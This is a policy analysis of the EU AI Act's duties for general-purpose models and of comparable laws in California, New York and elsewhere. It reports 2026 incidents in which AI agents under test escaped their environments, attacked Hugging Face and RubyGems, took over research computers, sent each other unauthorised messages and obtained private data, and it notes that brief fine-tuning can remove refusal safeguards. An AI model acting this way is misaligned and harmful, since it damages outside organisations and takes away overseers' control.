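The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates both models and applications, although its first draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Developers must document the general-purpose models they supply in the EU and must test the most capable ones for large-scale risks. Separate rules cover high-risk applications in areas such as hiring and medicine. The European Commission, the EU's executive, began enforcing the rules on models in August 2026, but the main rules on high-risk applications will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

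### How a law about purposes came to cover models

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 as a kind of product safety law. A company's obligations would depend on its system's "intended purpose", meaning the use described in the company's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Software for sorting job applications would face strict rules, and a spam filter almost none. This approach suits a product with one main use but, as Küspert and colleagues pointed out during the negotiations, not general-purpose models, whose purposes are open by definition. OpenAI's GPT-3 was already part of more than 600 apps with over 100 intended purposes.

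The Council, which represents the member governments, had addressed the problem in 2022 with the plan that Engler criticised. ChatGPT's release that November made the problem urgent. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for "foundation models", its term for roughly the same thing as general-purpose models. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, in a history of AI definitions published by Aspen Digital, describe these duties as public disclosures that every developer of such a model would have to make, regardless of how risky its applications were.

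In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued that the Act should regulate applications and not the technology itself, and that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Lenhart and colleagues attribute the Council's position to a fear of holding back innovation, especially at young European companies. Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were trying to compete with much larger American developers.

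The Commission suggested a compromise that would put heavy duties on only the most capable models, and negotiators agreed on a version of it that December. It gave Parliament binding duties for all general-purpose models, though light ones for most, and gave the three governments a voluntary code for developers, backed by legal duties.

### Which models and companies the law covers

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can form part of many applications. The definition applies however the developer supplies the model. The 2026 amendments left it unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

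A developer cannot easily tell from these words whether its model is general enough. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore give a rule of thumb. A model probably counts as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The rule has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model trained with ten times that much computation does not count if all it can do well is transcribe speech.

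The Commission based the figure on eight widely used models with roughly a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest of the eight, with 3.8 billion parameters, falls just below the threshold. The smallest, with 600 million, is above it because its developer trained it on about 11 times as much text. So even a very small model can count as general-purpose if it is trained on enough text.

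The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. Lenhart and colleagues note that the guidelines never define "competently", which leaves room for argument about a model that can attempt many tasks but does most of them badly.

The duties fall on the model's "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under its own name. This applies whether or not the provider charges for the model or has an office in Europe. Offering hosted access, publishing the weights and building the model into a phone app all count as supplying it.

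A developer can also become responsible without dealing with any European customer. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Canadian software firm, which builds it into an application sold in France. Under the Commission's guidelines, the American developer is the model's provider in the EU. If the developer had clearly forbidden European use, the Canadian firm would be the provider instead, and would have to document a model it had not trained, perhaps without the information to do so.

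### What every provider must do

Article 53, which the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces along with the official explanatory notes, sets out four main duties for providers of general-purpose models:

- keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request
- give information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems
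- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting owners who have opted out of having their work used
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Providers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

The duty to inform other companies is the main connection between the rules for models and those for applications. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the information must cover the model's intended tasks, the uses its developer allows, its technical design, what a company needs to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers must provide this without waiting for a request. The information should let another company understand what the model can and cannot do, and meet its own obligations under the Act.

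This would help the software firm that built a hospital triage tool on the imaginary model Larch learn about the model's known limitations before relying on it. But Article 53 does not require the developer to correct a weakness that matters only in emergency medicine, and the developer cannot document a fault it has not found. A firm that thinks a developer has broken the rules can complain through a dedicated channel, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

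Free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, partly because anyone can already inspect them. The exemption does not cover the copyright policy or the training summary, since published weights reveal little about the data used to train them. It also does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

| Duty | Ordinary general-purpose model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
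|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence fails this test if it allows only research or requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get separate permission. The developer also cannot charge for the model or offer it only on its own website alongside advertisements, but it can sell optional extras, such as technical support, if the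 model works without them. Developers of some open-weight models therefore have the full set of duties even though anyone can download the models.

### The systemic-risk class

Under Article 51, a model is classified as a systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

For many language models, the Commission's guidelines give a simple way to estimate training compute:

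*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

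This is 3.6 times the threshold. The guidelines accept an error of up to 30% in such estimates, which would make no difference here.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will pass the threshold. The developer usually knows this before training begins, because it has to reserve the chips in advance. Early notice matters most for models whose weights the developer plans to publish, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

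The guidelines also settle some disputes over which computation to count. If a developer generates 100 artificial examples, trains on the best ten and keeps them private, it must count the computation used to generate all 100. It does not have to count safety tests or failed experiments that only taught its staff something. If it "distils" a large model by training a smaller one to imitate it, it does not have to count the large model's training towards the smaller model's total. A distilled model could therefore be quite capable and still fall below the threshold.

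A threshold this simple will sometimes misclassify models, so the Act allows for corrections. The Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. It can consider the quality of the training data, how independently the model can act, which tools it can use, and how many businesses and individuals use it. The number of users is not a property of the model, so even this part of the law is not purely model-based.

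A developer can also argue that a model above the threshold does not belong in the class. The best argument is probably that the model is not among the most advanced. The Act compares each model with the current leaders, so this should become easier to show for a model just above 10^25 as the leaders improve, unless the Commission raises the threshold first. But developers can't rely on their safeguards as an argument, because the guidelines treat safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that the model doesn't pose it. The developer must meet the extra duties while the Commission considers its case.

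Article 55 sets out those duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the machines it runs on from attack. The Commission's list of relevant risks includes chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of control over AI, most of which rules on use handle badly.

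### The Code of Practice

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests a developer must run or how much risk is too much. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all general-purpose models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, is only for models with systemic risk.

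Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out ten commitments in the safety chapter. Together they create a process roughly like this:

1. The developer writes a framework that defines levels of risk, mainly by what a model can do. For each major risk, at least one level must be higher than its current model has reached. It also estimates when it will have a model that reaches a higher level than any of its existing models.
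2. It identifies the risks of a particular model, tests for them, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm could be.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case the tests missed something or people get around the safeguards.
4. If the risks are not acceptable, it adds safeguards, restricts access or withholds the model, then assesses the risks again.
5. By the time of release, it gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, a report explaining why it went ahead. The AI Office can sometimes allow up to 15 more working days for the full report.

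The developer does not need the AI Office's permission to release the model. The developer also defines its own risk levels and judges whether it has met them. This makes the Code flexible, which is useful while testing methods are changing so quickly, but two companies could reach different conclusions about very similar models. The AI Office sees each company's reasoning, test results and samples of the model's answers, so it can at least compare them.

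Outsiders also have a role. Signatories must usually give independent evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules and publish unwelcome findings. For serious incidents, a signatory must send its first report within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved:

| What the model contributed to | Deadline for the first report |
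|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The safety chapter applies to models, not applications, but developers must still consider, as far as they can foresee it, what software people will connect to the model and how much computing power will be available when it runs. If they use the model in their own products, they must monitor it there too. These requirements partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that safety depends on context. A developer can foresee that people will connect its model to a web browser, but is much less likely to foresee how one hospital's nurses will use a ranking of patients.

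Under one of the chapter's exceptions, the Code does not require a developer to protect a model's weights if anyone can already download a more capable model. Stealing the weaker model would give a criminal little that the public does not already have.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatures, including those of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now has a shorter list of 21 companies, including Anthropic, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The last two were at the centre of the French and German worries in 2023. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese open-weight developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

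Companies that do not sign the Code have the same legal duties but must show compliance in another way. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's and explain any gaps. They may also get more requests for information and access to their models. Signing can count in a company's favour when the Commission sets a fine, but it is not conclusive proof of compliance. So the main benefit of signing is probably a simpler relationship with the regulator.

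### When someone else changes the model

Many European companies adapt other developers' models instead of training their own. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that a company making a small modification should not have all the burdens of a model provider. Applying that principle requires deciding which modifications count as small.

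Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for this is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example above, a third is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Further training of all 400 billion parameters costs about 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per token, which gives these results:

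| Change to the model | Computation | Share of the original | New provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New standing instructions, no training | None | 0% | No |
| Further training on 1 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.007% | No |
| Further training on 100 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.7% | No |
| Further training on 6 trillion tokens | 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 40% | Yes |

A company would have to train this model on more than 5 trillion extra tokens to become a provider. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently pass the test, and says the rule is mainly meant for a future in which companies use more computation to modify models.

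Oddly, as the third row of the table shows, a company that used 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP to modify one of the world's most capable models would not be a provider, while a company that used the same amount to train a small language model from scratch probably would be, because it would exceed the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission chose a relative threshold for modifiers because the same change takes more computation on a larger model. This is a sensible way to treat modifiers of large and small models equally, but it measures how much work the modifier did rather than how dangerous the resulting model is.

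Further training on a billion tokens can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but it uses only a five-thousandth of the computation that would make the modifier a provider. It may be more than enough to stop an open-weight model from refusing harmful requests. If the modifier then publishes the altered weights, it would ordinarily have no duty as a model provider to test them, report incidents or tell the Commission. Other laws may still apply, especially if the modifier helps someone commit a crime.

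Companies will probably rely on the one-third figure, because the Commission presents it as the test in its FAQ. The Commission could still argue that the figure is only an indicator and that the real criterion is a change in systemic risk. In principle, it could then treat a dangerous modification as significant even if it used little compute.

A better defence of the rule is that the original developer is still responsible for foreseeable changes. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee the effects of larger modifications, which implies that the developer should plan for smaller ones. The Code likewise calls for safeguards that withstand attempts to remove them by further training, given how the developer releases the model. This works quite well for hosted models, whose developers can control who retrains them. The developer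 of an open-weight model can account for this risk only before publishing the weights. If the safeguards later turn out to be easy to remove, nobody downstream has taken over the developer's duty.

A company that crosses the threshold needs to document only its own changes and the new data. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, the modified model is also classed that way, and the company must assess and reduce its risks. If the company cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original developer used, the threshold for modifying such a model is a third of 10^25 FLOP. In the example, that would reduce the limit from 5 trillion extra tokens to about 1.4 trillion.

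When developers update their own models, the Commission applies a different rule and treats everything they do after the start of a model's main training run as part of the same model's life. Frequent updates therefore don't create new models with separate paperwork, but the developer has to keep its documents and risk assessments current. This removes some of the uncertainty that Ball saw in applying rules to models that change almost every week.

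### Model rules and high-risk applications

The original part of the Act still regulates applications by their intended purpose. An AI system is "high-risk" if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, or if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a machine. The company that supplies such a system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Employers, hospitals and others that deploy it have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring the results.

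For the triage tool built on Larch, the model's developer would therefore have to document Larch and test it for systemic risks. The software firm would have to show that the finished tool was suitable for ranking emergency patients, and the hospital would have to use it properly. If Larch's developer sold its own triage tool, it would have the duties of both a model provider and a system provider, as the extract from the Act's preamble in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* confirms.

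General-purpose chatbots are harder to fit into this scheme. Lenhart and colleagues give the example of a teacher who grades students with a language model. Grading is a high-risk use, and under the Act a person who gives a system a new high-risk purpose can become its provider. It is unclear whether the teacher or the school would have to produce the risk management and documentation expected of a software company. Making the model's developer responsible instead would face Engler's objection that a single model has too many uses.

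The AI Office supervises all general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most applications. If the same company provides both the model and the application, the AI Office supervises both. The AI Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

The Omnibus also delayed parts of the timetable. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives companies time to prepare while technical standards and assessment procedures are still under development. The EU rushed the Omnibus through just before the original deadline, and it took effect on 27 July. Wilson Sonsini (2026) confirms that it did not delay enforcement against model providers, which began on 2 August.

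| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties, including by fines | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for models already on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk applications on the list of purposes | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
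| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Some rules on applications already apply. Chatbots must tell people that they are talking to an AI unless this is obvious, and the Act bans certain practices. The Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of children, or of identifiable adults without their consent. It covers systems intended for this purpose, and also systems without reasonable safeguards whose design makes such images a foreseeable and repeatable result. So the EU has moved away from relying on intended purpose even in some of its rules for applications. The ban is narrower than the one proposed in Texas's HB 1709, which depended on capability alone.

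For at least 16 months, the Commission can enforce the duties of model developers while the main duties for high-risk applications do not yet apply. Larch's developer must already give the software firm enough information for the firm to meet its obligations under the Act. But the firm would need much of that information for risk management, which it does not yet have to carry out. Until it does, patients must rely on medical device law, ordinary liability and the hospital's care in choosing the tool.

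## Does the EU's law reach a model that has not been released?

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on a developer placing a model on the EU market, and the Act exempts research and testing before that point. In 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face and other organisations during tests, and OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The European Commission says it has the powers it needs and may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027.

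### The wording of the Act

An AI system comes under the Act when its provider places it on the market or puts it into service, and putting it into service can include using it in-house in the EU. For general-purpose models, *Article 2* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) mentions only placing on the market. Under the definitions examined in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for others to distribute or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", even if it charges nothing.

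Three provisions protect research:

- Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service.
- Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before release from the definition of a general-purpose model.

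Under recital 97 of the Act's preamble, the duties for models should apply "once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market". Recitals help courts interpret the Act's articles but cannot override them.

### The argument that the incidents fall outside the law

The exemption in Article 2(8) explicitly mentions testing, which includes tests that go badly wrong. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, who calls the Act "product legislation" and says there is no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing. A law about products seems a poor fit for OpenAI's research model if that model never became a product.

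Another reason for the exemption is practical. Developers find out whether a model can hack by letting it try, and they might run fewer of these tests if each one brought new legal duties. Victims can still rely on the rest of EU law, because Article 2(8) requires researchers to comply with it.

Under Article 2(8), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Although the agents did reach the real world, that phrase probably refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, not to laboratory exercises from which agents escaped, because recital 25 mentions such testing alongside regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out new systems under supervision.

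### The argument that the law applies

Some of the models were already products, including Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models in Anthropic's incidents. Article 2(8) exempts only tests run before a model reaches the market, so it would not exempt any test of Opus 4.7 that Anthropic ran after releasing it to the public.

The Commission told Soares that, for a model a developer plans to release, the duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Code of Practice, which both companies signed, supports this. Pistillo quotes its call for developers to manage risk "along the entire model lifecycle", including during development, and their commitment to "only proceed with the development" of a model if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The Act's duty to notify the Commission of a large model also fits this reading, because it often arises before training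 begins.

The weakness of the lifecycle argument is that it depends on an eventual release. A developer that intends to sell a model can work backwards from the release to assess the risks in time. If the developer never intends to sell it, the model may never count as a general-purpose model under the Act, and the duties would then have no lifecycle to apply to.

The Commission could avoid this problem by looking at the companies' other models. Stanciuc, summarising a Bloomberg report, writes that people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI sells models that the Act does cover, and it must assess their risks and protect them from theft. If those models share training methods with the research model, OpenAI's observations in May were also evidence about them. The agents also took control of a cluster of OpenAI's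 research computers, so the Commission could ask whether the agents could have reached the weights of a released model. This seems to be the Commission's best argument for the Hugging Face case, because it doesn't require the Act to cover the research model. But the Commission would still have to show a failure concerning a released model, which the attack alone doesn't prove.

### Does internal use count as release?

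A more ambitious argument is that a developer can place a model on the market without giving it to anyone else. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act. Pistillo gives the most detailed version of the argument:

1. To get much use out of a model, a developer has to connect it to tools, data and computers. This makes it part of an AI system.
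2. If the developer's staff use that system for their work in the EU, the developer has put the system into service there.
3. Under recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".

Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be strange, because the Act would then cover a developer's internal systems if they ran on weak, specialised models but not if they ran on its most powerful general-purpose ones.

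The main obstacle is another sentence in recital 97, which exempts a model from the duties if a company uses it for "purely internal processes", provided that these processes are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* concludes that the Act generally does not cover internal use, unless that use fails one of these conditions.

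Both conditions leave room for dispute. If the developer of the imaginary model Larch uses it to write most of the code for a successor that the developer will sell, Larch is arguably essential to providing that product. An internal agent that obtains strangers' private data, as OpenAI's did, has arguably affected their rights.

Article 2(6) exempts scientific research, and a developer might argue that building a successor qualifies. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" work, but the Act defines neither term. Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law. There, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would count as scientific research, but using Larch to improve the next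 commercial model would not.

Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is science on an enormous scale, and EU data protection law counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific. Still, Article 2(6) requires research to be the "sole purpose", which is hard to claim for a model that also speeds up a company's product development.

The table shows how much depends on these disputes, taking Larch as a model above the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

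| What the developer does with Larch | If only a release counts | On the broader readings |
|---|---|---|
| Tests it after releasing it in the EU | Covered | Covered |
| Tests it before a planned EU release | Not yet covered | Covered from the start of the main training run |
| Never releases it, but staff in the EU use it to build products | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Never releases it and only tests it | Not covered | Unclear, and outside the Act on Pistillo's reading |
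| Uses it only in California, and nothing it produces is used in the EU | Not covered | Not covered |

OpenAI's research model seems closest to the fourth row, unless the company's staff in Europe were already using it for other work. So the Act may cover the most serious incident least clearly.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission's AI Office could not compel developers to do anything until 2 August 2026. Before then it relied mainly on what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", and Wilson Sonsini reports that these remain its preferred first step. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July, when many of the duties already applied but the Office could not yet enforce them. A company might therefore object to a fine for what it did that month.

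The Commission used its new powers within weeks. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the questions covered protection against the theft of models by people or other AI systems, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release.

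More incidents came to light in September. Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a hacking test, partly by guessing login details that it treated as part of the exercise. Soares also reports that the Commission says OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. This suggests that the Commission thinks at least the duty to report incidents extends to testing.

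Euronews revealed on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). Five days before the Euronews report, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had told the Act's panel of independent experts that the first requests covered, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Lawyers objected that the research exemption put testing out of the Act's reach.

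Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. Stanciuc adds that the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU. On 6 December the Commission was still saying publicly that it had only sent requests and was "currently assessing" the replies.

### What the Commission can order

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the Commission can use in sequence.

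| Power | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand technical documents, risk reports and other evidence of compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and its source code, if the documents are not enough or the expert panel raises an alert |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require a developer to comply or reduce a risk and, in the most serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

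The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. The Commission can also fine companies that ignore its requests or refuse access to their models.

The most drastic measures would achieve little in the Hugging Face case. There is no product to recall if a model was never on the market, and OpenAI has already deactivated the research model. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that preventing the next incident matters more, because a company can always say it has shut one model down and moved to another. Pandit suggests that regulators might restrict models' internet access until a developer has fixed its safety problems.

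A settlement could achieve something similar. If a developer offers to address a systemic risk, for example by isolating its test machines, the Commission can make that commitment legally binding and close the matter. EU competition authorities often end cases this way, without a formal finding that the company broke the law. A settlement might make OpenAI's tests safer sooner than a court case would, but other developers still wouldn't know whether the research exemption protects them.

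### A small office for a large task

The AI Office has few people for this work. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported that only 40 of its staff dealt with AI safety, not many more than the companies that received the first requests. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The gap is large, though the two figures may not count the same jobs. The July 2026 amendments to the Act also gave the office more applications to supervise.

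Outside help is also limited because, as Christoph notes, few independent experts are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models. The EU plans to expand its own capacity to run such tests, especially in cybersecurity, but Virkkunen expected this to be ready only by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). For now, the AI Office has to rely heavily on what developers tell it, and the unreported incident in May shows how that can fail.

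The best reason for optimism is the Digital Services Act. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the Act's main duties taking effect. No fines followed in the first year, but Christoph thinks the early cases persuaded other platforms to take the law more seriously. But the team behind those cases had more staff, as well as years of experience in competition law.

### A model-based law with a use-based gap

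A law can regulate models and still depend on their release. The AI Act's rules for models were supposed to cover dangers that rules on applications miss, but they may not apply until a developer supplies the model to somebody. Rules on applications don't apply until somebody uses a model for a listed purpose. Neither kind of rule clearly covers a developer that runs a powerful model only on its own computers.

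The gap in the Act is the smaller of the two, because a developer that plans to release a model must prepare for its duties in advance. It still matters, because GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Pistillo also cites a METR estimate that the best internal models in early 2026 were about two months ahead of the best public ones. A developer that wants a model mainly to speed up its own research could even keep it in-house indefinitely.

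Legislators could close much of the gap by making duties begin at training or first internal use. EU law already does this in its notification rule, which can apply to a planned training run. Applying every duty that early would burden research, but a narrower rule could require developers only to isolate dangerous tests, protect the weights and report serious incidents.

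## Where have other governments attached the duties?

California and New York go further than the EU in covering internal use in their laws. Both base duties on the computation a developer uses in training, and both ask large developers how they manage unreleased models. China focuses on services offered to the public, while Britain relies on its regulators' existing powers. South Korea combines a test for models with a list of sensitive uses.

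| Law | Trigger | Duty-bearer | Timing | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Training with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million | Developer | Before training, before release and after incidents | Safety plan, means of shutdown, outside audits, no release at an unreasonable risk of disaster |
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Training with more than 10^26 operations, with further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developer | From the start of training, at each release and regularly during internal use | Published safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports |
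| New York, RAISE Act as amended (in force from January 2027) | The same | Developer | The same, plus a filing before a large developer may develop or operate a model | The same, with faster incident reports |
| China, Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | A generative AI service for the public in mainland China | Service provider, even if it uses another firm's model | Before launch for services that could sway public opinion, and afterwards | Security assessment, registration, lawful training data, control of content |
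| South Korea, AI Basic Act (in force since January 2026) | Training compute plus two other tests, or a "high-impact" use | Developers and companies that build on their models | Throughout the system's life | Risk assessment and management, notices to users |
| United Kingdom | An activity that a regulator already supervises | Usually the deployer or an online platform | Depends on the regulator | Existing duties, applied to AI |

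### California and New York

SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a disaster. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that using size to decide which models to cover could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

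A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold and also applies regardless of where a model is deployed. The duties changed much more than the trigger, as SB 53 drops SB 1047's ban on risky releases, its shutdown requirement and its compulsory audits. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of the new law. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the governor's expert report, which emphasized transparency, encouraged the bill's sponsor to take this approach. The veto is therefore weaker evidence against model-based triggers than its wording implies.

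AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law, requires anyone who trains a model above the threshold to publish basic information when releasing it, such as its intended uses, and to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish a framework explaining how it tests for and responds to catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It lists three ways a model might cause such harm: giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, and escaping the control of its developer or user.

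The developer chooses its own risk thresholds and tests, but it must follow the framework it publishes. Failing to do so can break the law.

Several provisions of SB 53 address internal use. The framework must cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model gets around its overseers. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. If the developer of the imaginary model Larch has enough revenue, these duties apply even if it never sells access to the model. It is disputed whether the EU's AI Act would impose duties in that case.

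SB 53's incident reporting rules are less thorough. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face caused any of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents did send each other unauthorised messages, but it is debatable whether this meets all of those conditions, so a developer could plausibly conclude that it had nothing to report. According to a comparison that Schwab and colleagues cite, neither SB 53 nor the EU's law requires developers to report near misses.

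New York's law went through a similar change before it took effect. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. According to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*, it required safeguards to keep a model's release from creating an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or about $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced most of the text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*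 reports that the law no longer has a separate test for training costs.

The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, still differs in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a covered model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is little for companies of this size.

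The demands may grow again. In May 2026 the state senator who had sponsored the original RAISE Act introduced two more bills in the New York State Senate. *S. 10456* (2026) would set minimum standards for developers' frameworks, and *S. 10373* (2026) would have third parties verify compliance. Illinois has also enacted a law of this kind, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

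### Congress and the states

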